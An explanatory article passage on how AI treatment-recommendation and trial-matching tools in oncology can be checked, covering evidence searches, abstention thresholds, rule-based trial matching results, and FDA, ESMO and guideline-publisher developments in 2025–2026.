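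A mismatch also doesn't always make the advice wrong. Trials often leave out frail or elderly patients, but oncologists still have to treat them with the evidence they have. It makes more sense for the software to report which condition failed than to delete the recommendation, so the doctor can decide whether the difference matters.

The check requires a model call per condition and a list of each source's conditions. Much of the listing could be done once, when the builder loads the source. But if the graph has no field for the line of therapy, the software would have to find it in the trial report.

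### Looking for better evidence

A system that has already chosen a drug tends to find support for it. For the fifth check, the software should therefore search again using the patient's details without the drug's name, then search separately for resistance, warnings and newer approvals involving the drug.

For the invented patient, the first of these searches should return the FDA approval of February 2026, which adds chemotherapy to the two drugs and is based on a trial in previously untreated patients. The software can then draft a new recommendation from that approval and send it back to the first check.

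There is indirect evidence that this step would help. In the MedMisBench test, false statements overturned far fewer correct answers when they appeared with a true statement supporting the right answer. The test supplied that true statement, but a clinical system has to find it. A graph loaded in January 2026 would return nothing about the new approval, and the software could treat that gap as a lack of conflicting evidence. The extra searches also take time and give the model more text to misread.

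### When the system should decline to answer

With that older graph, the system should report that its only evidence comes from patients who had already had treatment, and leave the choice to the doctor. This is called abstention. Suppose a right recommendation brings a benefit $b$ over no recommendation, a wrong one does harm $h$, and the chance of being right is $p$. Answering is worthwhile only if $pb > (1-p)h$, which means

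$$p > \frac{h}{b+h}$$

If recommending the wrong drug does nine times as much harm as recommending the right one does good, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. In the dermatology study described earlier, only answers with a citation that most of the physicians found supportive would have passed that threshold.

Language models do not reliably withhold a recommendation when they should, as the earlier cases of missing test results and invented drugs showed. Ordinary code can instead block the recommendation whenever an earlier check fails.

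When the system abstains, the doctor loses whatever help it would have given. The cases it declines will probably include many rare cancers and unusual treatment histories, where an oncologist most wants a second opinion. A system can also score very well on the questions it answers just by refusing the hard ones, so developers should publish the share of questions answered alongside the accuracy.

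### Keeping the rules outside the language model

Some designs use a language model to read the patient's notes but not to decide whether the patient qualifies for a trial. Developers call these designs neuro-symbolic because they combine a neural network (the language model) with explicit rules. As OncoDaily's *Neurosymbolic AI for Smarter Clinical Trial Matching in Lung and GU Cancer* explains, the model extracts the tumour type, biomarkers, earlier lines of therapy and general fitness, and links them to standard medical codes. A knowledge graph holds the trial's entry criteria as rules, and software applies them, including numeric limits and the minimum gap since the last treatment.

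For BEACON, a rule would require at least one earlier line of therapy. If the model extracts "0" from the notes, the code always rejects the match, however persuasive the trial's results are.

Loaiza-Bonilla, Yost, Kurnaz and colleagues (2026) tested such a design in routine care, in *Transforming oncology clinical trial matching*. Over 12 months, their system screened 3,804 consecutive patients whose cancer had spread or progressed. The platform belongs to Massive Bio, a company that stands to gain from a good result. CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* (2026), a commentary on the study, gives the scores as F1, which combines precision and recall:

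$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked directly | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 |
| GPT-4, told to reason in steps | 0.67 |
| Full system without the knowledge graph | 0.79 |
| Full system without separate agents for each task | 0.78 |
| Full system | 0.82 |

The commentary attributes most of the improvement to standardising the patient's data and applying the rules in code. The table doesn't support this. Removing the graph lowers the score by only 0.03, so most of the lead over GPT-4 must come from something else, perhaps the models' training on oncology text. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also years old, and a current model might do much better without any rules.

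The full system's F1 of 0.82 is also hard to reconcile with the published totals. Oncologists confirmed 17,912 of 23,912 patient-trial pairs (75%), so a program that accepted every pair would have an F1 of 0.86. The reported sensitivity and specificity, both about 0.84, would give 0.89 on the same pairs. The 0.82 therefore probably comes from a different set of pairs or another way of averaging, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which.

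The gain in auditability is more convincing. An auditor can read a rule, test it on made-up patients and get the same result each time. When the system rejects a trial, the doctor can see which condition failed, for example that the trial required earlier therapy and the system had recorded none. This also solves part of the faithfulness problem, because the rule in the log is the one that produced the decision, whereas a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

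But the rules can't correct a fact that the model extracted wrongly. CancerNetwork reports that 32% of the system's errors involved dates and sequences, such as approximate or inconsistent treatment timelines. Those facts are needed to work out a patient's line of therapy. Another 28% came from missing structured data, often when the notes implied that a patient qualified but didn't state it. Ambiguous wording and negation accounted for 18%, scanning errors for 12%, and mismatches with the standard terms for 10%.

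Strict rules also reduce coverage. The system flags missing data instead of guessing, and it sent about a quarter of cases for human review. This caution is sensible but could disadvantage patients with scattered records. F1 was about seven points lower for Black patients than for white patients, a gap the study attributes mainly to incomplete documentation.

The rules also need maintenance, which reportedly takes a curator 20 hours and an oncologist four hours each month. Screening fell from about 120 minutes per patient to 30, so the time saved would offset the upkeep at 16 patients a month if the reported times hold elsewhere. Treatment guidelines may need more work than trials, because trials publish their entry criteria as a list while guidelines leave many conditions to the doctor's judgement.

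Loaiza-Bonilla and colleagues also found that the system's confidence scores were reasonably calibrated in the clinically relevant range, which is necessary for setting a threshold below which the system abstains. They measured how well the system matched patients to trials, but not whether patients joined the trials or benefited from them.

### The FDA's test of independent review

US law doesn't treat all decision software as a medical device. Software that escapes that category doesn't need the FDA's clearance or approval before sale. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January, sets out the four conditions that the software must meet:

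1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records, studies and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without dictating it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The 29 January version replaced the 6 January one and removed leftover references to urgent decisions from the discussion of the third condition. Urgency still matters under the fourth condition, because a doctor in a hurry has no time for a review. According to National Law Review, the FDA also added the software's level of automation as a factor under the fourth condition. Most choices of cancer drug leave enough time for a review, though emergencies do occur.

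A list of citations alone probably fails the fourth condition. The FDA gives two similar examples of tools that rank approved treatments using a database of clinical studies. The one for chemotherapy passes, but the one for depression fails.

| What the doctor receives | Chemotherapy tool: not a device | Depression tool: device | Bare list of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient details used in the search | Yes | Yes | No |
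| Full study reports | Identified | Not available | Sometimes, through links |
| Strength of each study | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
| Studies that best match the patient | Yes | No | No |
| Warnings and contraindications | Yes | No | No |

In another example, the FDA expects software based on guidelines to explain how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria and whether any expected information was missing. This is close to the fourth check above. A tool meeting this standard would have to show that BEACON's patients had been treated before and that this patient had not.

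More citations don't necessarily help. The FDA wants the information most relevant to a decision to come first, and it warns against overload. OpenEvidence averages 33 references per prompt, which seems hard to reconcile with this unless the tool also shows which few matter.

Citation faithfulness is a regulatory problem as well as a technical one, because under the FDA's wording the doctor is supposed to review the basis for the recommendation. If a model answers from memory and the software finds a source afterwards, the doctor reviews a document that played no part in the answer. A rule or graph path that determined the recommendation fits the FDA's wording much better.

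Software that reads a file of genetic variants from a sequencing machine and recommends approved drugs is a device, even if it cites its sources, because the FDA counts the file as a pattern. But software may escape regulation if the doctor types in the result of an FDA-authorised EGFR test for lung cancer and the software lists the drugs approved for use with that test. By analogy, typing in "BRAF V600E" from an authorised test could also be acceptable.

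A system that names one drug may not meet the third condition, because the FDA treats a specific treatment directive as going beyond support. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, describes this policy as a relaxation of the 2022 version. The policy makes the fourth condition more important, because a doctor who sees only one option has nothing to compare it with.

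The fourth condition requires that doctors be able to review the basis for a recommendation, but not that they do so. The FDA acknowledges automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, and notes that developers may sometimes need usability tests. But a tool could give doctors everything in the chemotherapy column and still mislead those who never open that column.

### Validation and records in Europe

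The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) puts more weight on testing the tool than on letting the doctor inspect its reasons. In October 2025 it released guidance on language models, in which a panel of 20 experts set out 23 consensus statements (ESMO, 2025). Under this guidance, tools for health professionals need formal validation, openly stated limits and a human who is accountable for the decision. Background systems, including trial matching, need testing before use, continuous monitoring, and revalidation whenever their data sources change. For a graph that takes in guideline updates every week, revalidation could mean running an automatic set of test cases on each new version.

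ESMO's guidance isn't law. It covers only systems that assist a clinician, and ESMO left autonomous agents for later. The guidance's journal abstract, *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (2025), warns against using tools without supervision or validation.

Incomplete patient records threaten the fourth check in particular. Miriam Koopman, who co-wrote the guidance, said in ESMO Daily Reporter's *Harnessing Large Language Models in oncology* that missing data in a record can lead a model to invent clinical details. She added that almost every hospital in the EU has its own record system. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, is meant to create a common framework for using and exchanging these records. If it works, software in one hospital would be more likely to have access to a record of a drug the patient had already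 received in another.

### Guideline publishers enter the market

Professional bodies now control much of the material these tools depend on. NCCN requires a licence for any commercial use of its content, according to its *Health Information Technology Licenses* page, so a company needs one to build and sell a graph of NCCN guidelines.

NCCN has licensed its guidelines to OpenEvidence, as The ASCO Post's *NCCN Guidelines to Be Integrated Into OpenEvidence's Medical AI Platform* reported in November 2025. By April 2026, OpenEvidence was showing NCCN's treatment flowcharts in its answers, with links to the originals. The company describes a rigorous quality review by NCCN, but its announcement gives no error rate. The review should make outdated or misread flowcharts less common, but it is less clear how NCCN could review every answer the model writes for a particular patient.

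The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) built its own tool, the Guidelines Assistant, with Google Cloud and launched it in May 2025. Clifford Hudis, ASCO's chief executive, described it in The ASCO Post's *How the AI-Powered ASCO Guidelines Assistant Is Improving Clinical Decision-Making*. The tool answers only from ASCO guidelines and is supposed to indicate when they contain no answer. Clicking a reference opens the guideline with the supporting sentences highlighted, and Hudis thinks users should always click.

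This is a good design for the first three checks, and it includes a form of abstention. It helps less with the fourth, because a highlighted sentence can be accurate but concern patients at another stage of treatment. Hudis says the tool isn't meant for clinical decision support, but a doctor who asks it about a treatment during a clinic may well use it that way.

Restricting the tool's sources removes unsuitable documents, but models still make unsupported claims even when given the right guideline sections. ASCO's claim that the tool "removes the accuracy concerns" associated with public AI tools (quoted in Medical Independent, 2025) therefore goes too far. Hudis himself acknowledges that early users quickly found answers that fell short.

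In May 2026, ASCO also took NCCN's approach and licensed its guidelines, figures and flowcharts to OpenEvidence. ASCO plans a Guideline Generator as well, which Hudis mentions in a Wolters Kluwer announcement as one of several AI tools to simplify the use and production of guidelines. If a model's mistake got past the panel and into a published guideline, a citation to that guideline would pass the first three checks.
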